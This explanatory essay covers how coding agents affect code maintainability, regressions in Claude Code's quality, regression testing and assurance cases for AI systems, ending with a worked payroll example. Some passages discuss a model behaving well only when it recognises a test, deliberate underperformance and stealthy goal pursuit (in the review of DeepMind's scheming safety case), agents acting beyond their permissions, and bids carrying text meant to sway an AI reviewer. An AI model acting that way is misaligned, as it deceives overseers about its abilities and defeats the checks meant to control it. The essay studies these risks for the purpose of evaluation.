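A metric can miss this. Suppose, for example, that a human-written function stops with an error when a tenant's record lacks an income figure, while the agent's version returns zero. The two functions have the same length and the same number of paths, and both pass the tests if no test includes such a record. The next programmer, expecting an error, adds code to catch it and ask the tenant for the missing figure. With the agent's version, that code never runs, and the tenant appears to have an income of zero.

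Such differences explain only part of the loss. A model classified 20.6% of the failures as caused by changes in how the code handled input or errors, and the causes of about three quarters remain unknown. Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted when working agent code would make the next task fail.

Clean code may help on average. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents' work on matched pairs of cleaner and messier code, and concluded that the principles that make code easier for people to maintain also appear to help agents. But a metric can be related to maintenance effort across many projects and still be a poor guide to which of two working functions will be harder to maintain.

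### Longer sequences and structural checks

Other benchmarks follow agents for longer but give up the comparison with human starting code. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program from nothing and then extend it through a series of new specifications. One program first searches Python files, then has to support two more languages, and then more complicated patterns. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. The specifications describe only outward behaviour, so the agent has to choose a design and then build on it in later steps.

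None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of steps. It got the new features right at 28.1% of steps, so at nearly half of those it failed a test from an earlier step. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that unrepaired failures cause much of the damage.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure what they call structural erosion. Each function gets a mass,

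mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-maintained Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the human projects. Instructions to avoid sloppy code cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully passed steps also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with these instructions, most models' code got worse as the program grew. These figures suggest that agents' code may be harder to maintain, but they don't measure how much harder. Erosion is calculated from the kind of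 metric that predicted little in CodeThread, and a program that grows from nothing in a few steps may not be comparable with an established project.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, use longer stretches of real history. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of a project and aims at a version that is on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) newer. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. After round *i*, the score *a_i* is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed, and is negative if they have broken more than they fixed. The overall EvoScore is a weighted average,

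EvoScore = Σ γ^i *a_i* / Σ γ^i,

where a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.47 and the second 0.63, because its code was still improving at the end.

Most of the 20 models broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models completed more than half of the tasks without breaking any. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. However, the rules barred both agents from running the tests themselves, which most developers would find a strange way to work. Scores in SWE-CI or SlopCodeBench could also fall either because the tasks get harder or because the inherited code gets worse, and neither benchmark can separate these causes as the paired experiments do.

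A more targeted approach is to check for one particular design mistake. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ projects, each with ordinary tests and a hidden check of the code's structure. Across 23 set-ups of models and agents, 13.3% of all attempts passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check. These made up more than a quarter of the attempts that passed the ordinary tests.

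In one project, the agent has to extend a function called "add" to more and more types of number. Most set-ups produced a separate copy of the function for each type, while the check requires one general version. A maintainer might reasonably accept four one-line copies. Some of the checks look for particular patterns in the text of the code, so a failure means that the code broke a rule chosen by the people who wrote the check. A team with firm design rules could enforce them the same way.

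### When people maintain the code

In all these experiments, agents do the later work, but in practice people still do most of it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 87.7% of the later modifications to agent-written code. Code that an agent can extend easily may be difficult for a person to extend, because people read more slowly and get tired of reading 3,000-line functions.

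The best experiment with human developers is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial. In its first phase, 76 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI assistance. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Those given AI-assisted code took about as long as those given the rest, and the quality of their results didn't differ significantly either.

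This is reassuring about the AI tools of late 2024, when the trial took place. The developers mostly used assistants that completed lines or answered questions, and they stayed in charge of the design, whereas today's agents often write the whole change. Several participants also thought the task was too simple, and a single small extension can't reveal problems that build up over years. Borg and colleagues cite a study of 806 software projects in which adopting the AI code editor Cursor sped up development but also made the code substantially more complex.

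Field data on agents are mixed. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,000 files from 100 popular projects and found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. Changes to AI-generated files most often added features, while changes to human-written files mainly fixed bugs. This could mean that the AI code has fewer bugs, that teams give agents less important files, or that developers avoid changing code that agents wrote. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that on several measures of quality and maintenance they differed more from each other than from people, so results for one agent may not apply to another.

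A maintainer also needs to understand the code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment with computer science students, novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. Participants understood more when the agent wrote simpler code. Before accepting a large piece of agent-written software, a company could test whether the code is understandable by asking a developer who didn't commission it to spend an afternoon making one realistic change without the agent. The result would be more informative than most code metrics.

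### Why test results expire

The AI system also has to change. After any change to the model, its instructions, tools, documents or settings, the old score applies only as far as someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

This is sometimes possible for ordinary software. Suppose a program has handled 3,000 random messages in a row correctly, which supports a failure rate below 0.1%. A programmer then changes a part that handles only messages about lodgers, which are 5% of all messages. If the program handles 300 new lodger messages correctly, its failure rate on those is below 1%, which adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate is still below about 0.15%, though with slightly less confidence than before.

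Nobody can tell in advance which answers a change to a language model will leave unaffected. A new sentence about lodgers in the assistant's instructions might affect its answer to any message. After that change, the 3,000 old passes are only a reason for optimism, and 300 new passes on a random sample support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, ten times the old bound.

Developers can reduce this problem by storing facts that are likely to change outside the model. If the income limit is in the rules document, updating it takes one edit, and the developers know which expected answers in the suite to update. If the model learned the limit in training, they can't correct it in a single place.

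### How Claude Code got worse in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a detailed account of updates that went wrong. Users had complained for weeks that the company's coding agent was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
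- On March 26, it changed how the agent resumed work after a break of more than an hour. The agent was supposed to discard its old reasoning once, to save money. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn and forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

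The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own daily use of the product. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff used different builds from the public, that the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and that the suite was too narrow to catch the effect of the new instruction. As with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, users noticed the problem before the company's evaluations detected it.

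Faults like the idle-session bug are hard to detect from an average success rate. Suppose that 10% of sessions include a long break, and the bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 78%. Testers would need about 6,500 random sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If they tested only sessions with a long break, about 80 with each version would be enough, but they would first have to think of including breaks in the test.

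Quality can also fall when nobody has deliberately changed the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran its models on three hardware platforms, which made the service harder to keep consistent. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

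### Regression suites, pinned versions and retesting

The usual protection is a regression suite, a set of tests that developers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. Each time they fix a fault, they add a test for it. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that such a suite would prevent much of the harm agents do to their own code. It works just as well for known faults in the AI system, such as the assistant's mistake about lodgers' wages.

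A regression suite can easily miss a small decline. On 300 test messages, a drop from 90% to 87% would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. Testing each change separately helps. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from its prompt one at a time, and now plans to run a broad suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt.

Customers can also pin a version, which means they keep using a fixed model until they have tested its successor. This prevents surprise model upgrades, but the rest of the system can still change. The changes in spring 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. A Claude Code user who had pinned the model would still have received the new instruction. In 2025 the fault was in the infrastructure, and according to Anthropic's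 log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the bugs affected even Opus 3, a model more than a year old. Suppliers also retire old models eventually, and a pinned assistant with June's rules will keep applying them after the rules change.

Retesting therefore has to cover the product that customers use, and continue even when the supplier hasn't announced a change. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build. For changes that might reduce quality, it also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases, so that a fault reaches fewer people before someone notices it. A gradual release only helps if the company can detect the fault in the small group that gets the change first, and can restore the old version.

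The association could ask its supplier for notice of every change and the right to return to the previous version. It could also send 50 test messages to the live assistant each night. If the assistant normally scores 90%, a fall to 60% would be obvious the next morning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87%, the association would need about 840 messages, which would take 17 nights, while Anthropic's word limit was in use for only four days.

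## How an assurance case argues from test results to fitness

Suppose the supplier reports that the benefits assistant answered 270 of 300 test messages correctly, and the housing association's board has to decide whether tenants can use it. The board needs to reason from "it scored 90%" to "it is fit for our tenants", and most of that reasoning usually goes unrecorded. An **assurance case** is a written, structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property for a stated use in a stated environment.

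In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) paraphrase the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines an assurance case as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports its top-level claim. The artefact includes a systematic argument, the underlying evidence and the explicit assumptions. It has to be auditable because the people who rely on it, such as the board, usually didn't run the tests.

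A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), from the 1970s a safety case had to explain how the design and the tests together make the system safe, and in the 1990s engineers began to organise that explanation around separate claims.

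### The parts of a case and how to draw them

The most widely used way to draw a case is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s, as Burr and Leslie (2021) recount in *Ethical Assurance*. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe its elements. For the benefits assistant, they might look like this:

| Part | Name and shape in GSN | Example |
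|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Goal (rectangle) | The assistant is fit for advising tenants on the heating allowance |
| Context | Context (rounded box) | Version 3 of the assistant, the association's own tenants, written messages in English |
| Argument step | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue separately about each thing that could stop a good score from helping tenants |
| Sub-claim | Goal (rectangle) | Answers that pass the test are answers an adviser would accept |
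| Evidence | Solution (circle) | An adviser's review of 100 answers that passed |
| Assumption | Assumption (oval marked A) | The benefits office announces rule changes before they take effect |

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link a claim to its context. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the argument for it is unfinished. A board member who sees six sub-claims and five diamonds can tell without reading the test report that the case isn't ready.

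The top claim needs the most care, because "the assistant is fit for purpose" is too vague to refute. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper mostly about robots, recommends that the claim specify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable.

### The premises behind a single score

The smallest possible case has one piece of evidence and one claim: the system scored 90% on suite B, so it is fit for use U. Here B is the 300 messages and U is advising tenants. The conclusion needs at least six premises:

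1. **Specification.** An assistant that meets the suite's standard 90% of the time would serve tenants well enough.
2. **Sample.** The assistant would pass about 90% of the larger set of messages from which the developers drew the 300.
3. **Grader.** Answers that pass are answers that a benefits adviser would accept.
4. **Conditions.** The assistant does as well on the messages it gets in use as on that larger set.
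5. **Users.** Tenants who get an acceptable answer understand it and act on it.
6. **Later change.** The assistant, the rules and the tenants stay as they were during the test, or someone notices the difference and retests.

The score supports only the premise about the sample. To see why, consider how Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence. They want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its negation, and one measure they discuss is

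(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of getting evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose for simplicity that the assistant's true pass rate on the larger set is either 90% or 80%. A result of 270 out of 300 is about 60,000 times as likely if the rate is 90% as if it is 80%, so the measure is almost exactly 1. This still assumes that the developers picked the 300 messages at random.

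The same result doesn't support the premises about the specification, the users, later change, the conditions or the grader, and a perfect score wouldn't either. The measure is 0 for the specification because the expected answers come from the rules document, so the assistant is just as likely to get 270 right if the document is out of date. It is also 0 for the users, because no tenant took part, and for later change, because June's result can't depend on what the supplier does in September. For the conditions, a model that takes care only when it recognises a test would score as well as one that always takes care. The result counts slightly against the premise about the grader, because a lenient grader makes high scores more likely.

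Bloomfield and Rushby find similar gaps in cases that look much stronger. In one of their examples, engineers support the claim that their grader is sound with extensive checks against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed "a little". The checks did not cover how the grader handles the changed requirements, so without more information they do not support the claim. In another example, the evidence is that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so the claim has to be that it passed N in a row with no other failures.

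### Listing the reasons to doubt each step

A **defeater** is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a log in which the assistant told a tenant who was entitled to the money not to claim it. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the developers tuned the assistant on the same 300 messages. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, the advice could be right and tenants might still not get the money.

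In eliminative argumentation, a team builds its confidence by listing such doubts and dealing with them one by one. It can remove a doubt by showing that it's unfounded, by fixing the system or by narrowing the claim. It can accept the risk, or it can record the doubt until better evidence arrives. For the assistant, the list might start like this:

| Premise | Reason to doubt it | Response |
|---|---|---|
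| Specification | The income limit rose in October, but the rules document dates from June | Remove: update the document and the expected answers, then rerun the suite |
| Sample | The developers wrote the messages themselves, and few mention lodgers | Remove: test on a random sample of real messages |
| Grader | It may pass answers with the right verdict but the wrong deadline | Remove: have an adviser read 100 passes, and correct the grader if necessary |
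| Conditions | The model may take more care when it recognises a test | Record: compare the test results with live conversations during a pilot |
| Users | Some tenants will give up on the fourteen-page form | Remove: narrow the claim to giving advice, and offer help with the form separately |
| Later change | A small decline after an update could go unnoticed for weeks | Accept: an adviser reviews every "no", which limits the harm |

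Narrowing the claim is legitimate, but the board then has to remember that it's approving a system that gives good advice, without evidence yet that more tenants will get the allowance.

Some engineers summarise such a list as *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters and *x* is the number the team has resolved. The table would give 5|6. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The one unresolved defeater could be enough to invalidate the case. A team could also reach 25|26 by adding twenty trivial defeaters and resolving them.

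An assurance case can record a doubt without anyone acting on it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which its authors had finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards open. The review concluded that careful work on the case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

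Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety", and they worry that safety cases for advanced AI could fail in the same way. They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. They think many AI developers treat it as a justification to write just before release, after the team has made the important decisions. Their reply answers Greenblatt only if companies start early, which commercial deadlines make difficult.

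Confirmation bias is a related problem, since the people who write a case usually want the system approved. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that a separate team write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false. The association could ask an adviser to argue that the assistant leaves some entitled tenants worse off than the phone line does. The adviser would need only one strong reason, while the supplier has to answer every serious doubt.

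### How Assurance 2.0 treats gaps and leftover doubt

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's framework for making assurance cases more rigorous. Many assurance cases have sub-claims that suggest the claim above them but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if the sub-claims are. This usually means adding a "side claim." To get from the six premises to fitness, for example, the association would have to claim that nothing else could make the assistant unfit. Anyone asked to defend that claim would soon notice that none of the premises covers privacy.

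If a team can't close a gap yet, it can add an unsupported side claim that amounts to "something missing here". The case stays visibly incomplete, and work on the system can continue.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the standard for a finished case indefeasibility. The team must have dealt with every doubt it identified, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Some residual doubt is unavoidable, but the case can still meet the standard if the team has examined the residual doubts and consciously accepted them. Merely recording a doubt isn't enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that this leaves the affected claim unsupported, along with every claim above it. In the table, the doubt about test conditions would therefore block the full launch until the pilot settled it or the board accepted the risk.

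Accepting a residual doubt requires some idea of how much harm it could do, which can be very hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to a safety case template on cyberattacks, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. One part of the template relies on detecting any new kind of AI-enabled attack within a day. Accepting the doubt that detection might take longer would require estimating the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. The association has an easier task, because it knows roughly how much a tenant loses by missing the allowance.

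### Why multiplying confidence misleads

Under Assurance 2.0, a single number can't express confidence in an assurance case, though a board may still want a percentage. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the three perspectives the framework uses instead: the argument for the claim, the argument against it, and the residual doubts.

People who do want a number often multiply their confidence in the premises. If the board is 95% confident in each of the six, this gives 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which is right only if the premises are independent. If all six doubts have one cause, such as a supplier that can't be trusted, then either all the premises hold or none does, and the answer is 95%. At the other extreme, if at most one premise can be false, the answer is 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70%.

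So multiplying can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose the assistant has a setting for how strictly it reads the rules. The developers are 60% confident that it isn't too strict and 60% confident that it isn't too lenient. Multiplying gives 36% confidence that it is neither. But the setting can't be too strict and too lenient at once, so the two 40% doubts add up to 80%, leaving 20%.

The error can be much larger when a team combines several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Two models that struggled with the same hard messages were both wrong 50 times as often as multiplying their error rates suggested. Two advisers who check the expected answers against the same outdated rules document will miss the same mistakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

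Bloomfield and Rushby allow confidence in sub-claims to be multiplied only when the sub-claims are independent. It is more cautious to add up the doubts about each sub-claim, which can't overstate confidence in a sound argument. This sum is exact only when no two sub-claims can both be false, although Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent.

Both methods require high confidence in each component. One small part of the cyberattack case has seven components, and Barrett and colleagues calculate that each would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. Both methods also give lower confidence to a more thorough case. If the association adds privacy as a seventh premise, its calculated confidence falls, even though the assistant is no riskier and the board understands it better.

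Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the pair altered the proposers' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that they check whether an argument is sound before calculating anything, and that their calculations are simpler than the ones Graydon and Holloway criticised. They advise against numerical estimates in most cases, and would rather vary rough numbers to find out which claims matter most. This is sensible because the board can learn that the users are the weakest point without believing any particular percentage.

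### A case for AI tender evaluation

Published work on AI safety cases sometimes relies on arguments nearly as simple as the one about suite B. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates inductive reasoning with a new language model that is judged safe because it matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. The argument also needs the premise that ChatGPT and Gemini are safe in the same use.

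Their main case study, a pilot system for scoring bids in government tenders, is more careful. Traditionally, two people score each bid independently and settle any differences by discussion or through a third person. The pilot replaced one of the two scorers with GPT-4o. The developers gave the model the bid and the scoring criteria, but deliberately didn't train it on past decisions because that training could have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so Lee and colleagues make a comparative claim, that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

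Lee and colleagues compared reviews of 200 synthetic tender cases. The AI and a person gave inconsistent reviews 2.8% of the time, which was below the preset limit of 5% and close to the 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the process. Comparing the AI with human reviewers is reasonable, since the government has to choose one or the other. But most of the steps from this result to their conclusion lack support.

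The biggest gap is between consistency and good decisions. The government wants to choose the best bid fairly, and two reviewers can agree on the wrong one. A second reviewer who copied the first would have an inconsistency rate of 0% and catch no mistakes. Human reviewers disagree partly because one has noticed something the other missed, so less disagreement could be a bad sign.

The 5% limit doesn't test the comparative claim either. Lee and colleagues define the added risk as the difference between the two rates, −0.2 percentage points, but compare the limit with the AI's own rate of 2.8%. An AI with a rate of 4.9% would also have passed, despite being over 60% less consistent than the human pair.

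The sample is small and artificial. If each case counted as either consistent or inconsistent, 6 inconsistent cases out of 200 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8%. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 2.8% of 200 isn't a whole number, so they presumably used a finer measure. Even so, a difference of 0.2 points on 200 cases could easily be chance. Nobody has shown that synthetic bids resemble real ones, whose writers have money at stake and may add text designed to sway an AI reviewer.

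The reviewers may also behave differently in use. The person and the AI worked independently during the test, but in the pilot the AI assists the remaining reviewer with assessments and justifications. If the reviewer reads these before scoring, the reviewer and the AI will agree more often, whether or not the scores get better.

Later changes to the model are a problem because its supplier controls the updates. Lee and colleagues discuss this risk in general and recommend monitoring fairness and agreement between the AI and the reviewer after adoption. But if an update led the AI to make a new mistake and the reviewer accepted it, agreement would stay high.

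The government could support several of these links without knowing the correct score for every bid. It could plant faults in some test bids, such as a missing insurance certificate or prices that don't add up, and count how many each pair of reviewers catches. It could also let the reviewer see the AI's assessment during the test, as in the pilot.

### A case that a model lacks a dangerous ability

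Developers of the most advanced models often use test results to show that a model can't do something, rather than that it can. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had done too poorly on tests of these abilities.

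In such a case, the company wants low scores, so errors that lower scores become dangerous because they make the model look safer. The grader may reject good answers, or the model may deliberately do badly.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the argument using Assurance 2.0. It finds that the results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment, partly because DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed. It was also unclear what "internal deployment" covered, and whether it included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

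The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything. The damage resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks. No test of the model's abilities could have exposed this weakness in the argument, because it lies in the assumption that severe harm requires those abilities.

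### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

This review is some evidence that structured arguments help, since it found serious gaps in a case that the reviewers call unusually explicit. But it took six people about four person-months, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed the framework. The team also began with an unstructured reading, in which each member listed concerns independently, so it's hard to tell how many of the problems the framework revealed. Two members tried weighing the evidence with the kind of measure described above, and found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

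A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to Yu and colleagues. Reviewers of such long cases may check the presentation and neglect the argument. Yu and colleagues tried using language models as reviewers and found them helpful, but the models sometimes invented problems or gave generic comments. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model they tested, and newer models would probably do better.

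There is little direct evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases explained how to write them or offered opinions, and very few evaluated whether they work. People usually argue for using them with AI because dangerous industries have used them for decades, and Feakins and colleagues note that influential proposals for AI safety cases depend on this argument. But those industries also have inspectors, incident reporting and engineering standards, any of which could explain a good safety record. Feakins and colleagues add that the argument fails if AI developers borrow the name without the methods.

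Burr and Leslie defend assurance cases by saying that writing one exposes gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the argument while there is still time to fix them. This is plausible, and a short case for the benefits assistant would take the association only a few days. Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of officials the same evidence about systems whose later record is known, and giving only one group the argument laid out as an assurance case. They could then compare how many bad systems each group approved and how many good ones it rejected.

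## A worked assurance case that covers unstated requirements

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees wants a coding agent to make changes to its payroll software, such as adding an allowance, updating a tax rate or fixing a report. One of the company's developers would review each change before it goes live. The company, the agent and the agent's results are invented, but the studies cited are real.

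Payroll mistakes hurt people who had no say in choosing the software. In 2016 the Canadian government moved 290,000 employees to a conventional payroll system called Phoenix. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), about 51% of employees had errors in their pay on one payday in April 2017. An assurance case for changing payroll software therefore has to cover employees' needs, including those nobody wrote down.

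### The claim and the numbers behind it

The company states its top claim like this:

> For twelve months from January, version 7 of the agent can carry out the payroll office's change requests, about 400 a year, in the company's own payroll code, with one of six payroll developers reviewing each change before release. This saves the developers time. At most one change a year leads to wrong payments, and the company corrects those within two working days.

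The last sentence sets how much harm is tolerable. It limits both the number of faulty changes and the delay, because a single fault could underpay one employee by £3 or leave all 2,000 without wages.

The claim also depends on reviewers who can read the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator without formal software training who used an agent to build a healthcare platform that is now in use. She couldn't realistically review all the source code, so she couldn't use a case like the payroll company's.

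The evaluation suite consists of 400 past change requests, each with tests. The agent passes 372 of them, or 93%. The developers review a random 100 of the passing changes and accept 70, so the acceptance rate for passing changes is probably between about 60% and 78%. If every change that fails its tests counts as unacceptable, about 65% of requests yield an acceptable change (0.93 × 0.70). That is about 260 of the 400 requests. About 112 more yield changes that pass the tests but would be rejected in review, and the other 28 yield changes that fail the tests.

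The next step is a nine-month shadow trial, in which the developers do their normal work while the agent handles the same requests on a copy of the system. The developers review and correct the agent's changes as they would in real use. The company then calculates everyone's pay with the copy and compares the results with what it actually paid.

No wrong payment occurs in 300 shadow changes. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of wrong payments per change. At 400 changes a year, the company can't rule out about four wrong payments a year. The true number may well be zero, but showing that it is no more than one would take 1,200 clean changes, or three years at this pace. The top claim is therefore unsupported as it stands.

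The company should also check how many of its own developers' changes led to wrong payments last year. If six did, it would be odd to reject the agent because it might cause four.

The shadow trial has gaps too. If it ran from March to November, it never produced a year-end tax statement. And if the agent and the developers misread a request in the same way, the two sets of payslips would match even though both were wrong.

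### What the suite leaves out

Mondal and Bhardwaj begin an evaluation by listing who is affected and what each group wants. In their invented rollout of a coding assistant, the list includes junior and senior engineers, security engineers, managers and end users. For payroll, it would include the reviewers, whoever maintains the code in three years, and the employees. Most of the rows below come from asking what could go wrong for each of these groups.

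| Property | What the suite shows | What is missing | Study that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 93% of past requests pass their tests | Whether passing changes meet the payroll office's needs and pay people correctly | The review of 100 passing changes and the shadow trial, extended to cover a year-end |
| Reviewers' workload | Nothing, since no reviewer takes part | Time spent instructing, checking and correcting the agent | Randomly assign real requests to the agent or a developer, and time the whole job |
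| Maintainability | Existing tests still pass after the change | Whether someone else can easily change the code later | Developers new to the code extend agent-written and human-written versions |
| Handling of unclear requests | Very little, if the requests in the suite are clear | Whether the agent asks or guesses | Remove a necessary detail from some requests, and count questions and wrong guesses |
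| Staying within permissions | Only the finished code | What the agent read, ran or altered along the way | Log every action in a test copy that contains bait, such as a fake password file |
| Effects on employees | Nothing | Who gets wrong, late or confusing payslips, and what it costs them | Compare shadow payslips by type of employee, then follow up with employees during a small release |

The workload row matters because the agent's only purpose is to save time. If developers redo every unacceptable change themselves, the agent saves time on four-hour jobs only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 2.6 hours on average (0.65 × 4).

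Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. While 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The payroll developers may therefore be less strict on a busy day than they were in the review of 100 changes. The company could check this by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

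Careful code review also doesn't guarantee careful control over what an agent does. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without a close look. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. These are self-reports from an exploratory survey, and quick approval can be sensible for harmless actions. But the review described in the top claim covers the code much better than it covers the agent's actions.

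For maintainability, SWE-Maintain suggests that agent code that passes the earlier tests is about as easy for agents to build on as human code. However, the payroll company's code is likely to be larger and older than most projects in that benchmark.

### Finding requirements that nobody wrote down

The six rows came from thinking about who could be harmed, and they may omit other important properties. Before searching for those, the company should check that it hasn't dropped any requirements it already knew about. To save time or money, Phoenix's managers removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of requests for retroactive pay. The Auditor General of Canada reviewed 111 of the 984 functions planned for launch and found 30 missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed testing, and nobody had retested them.

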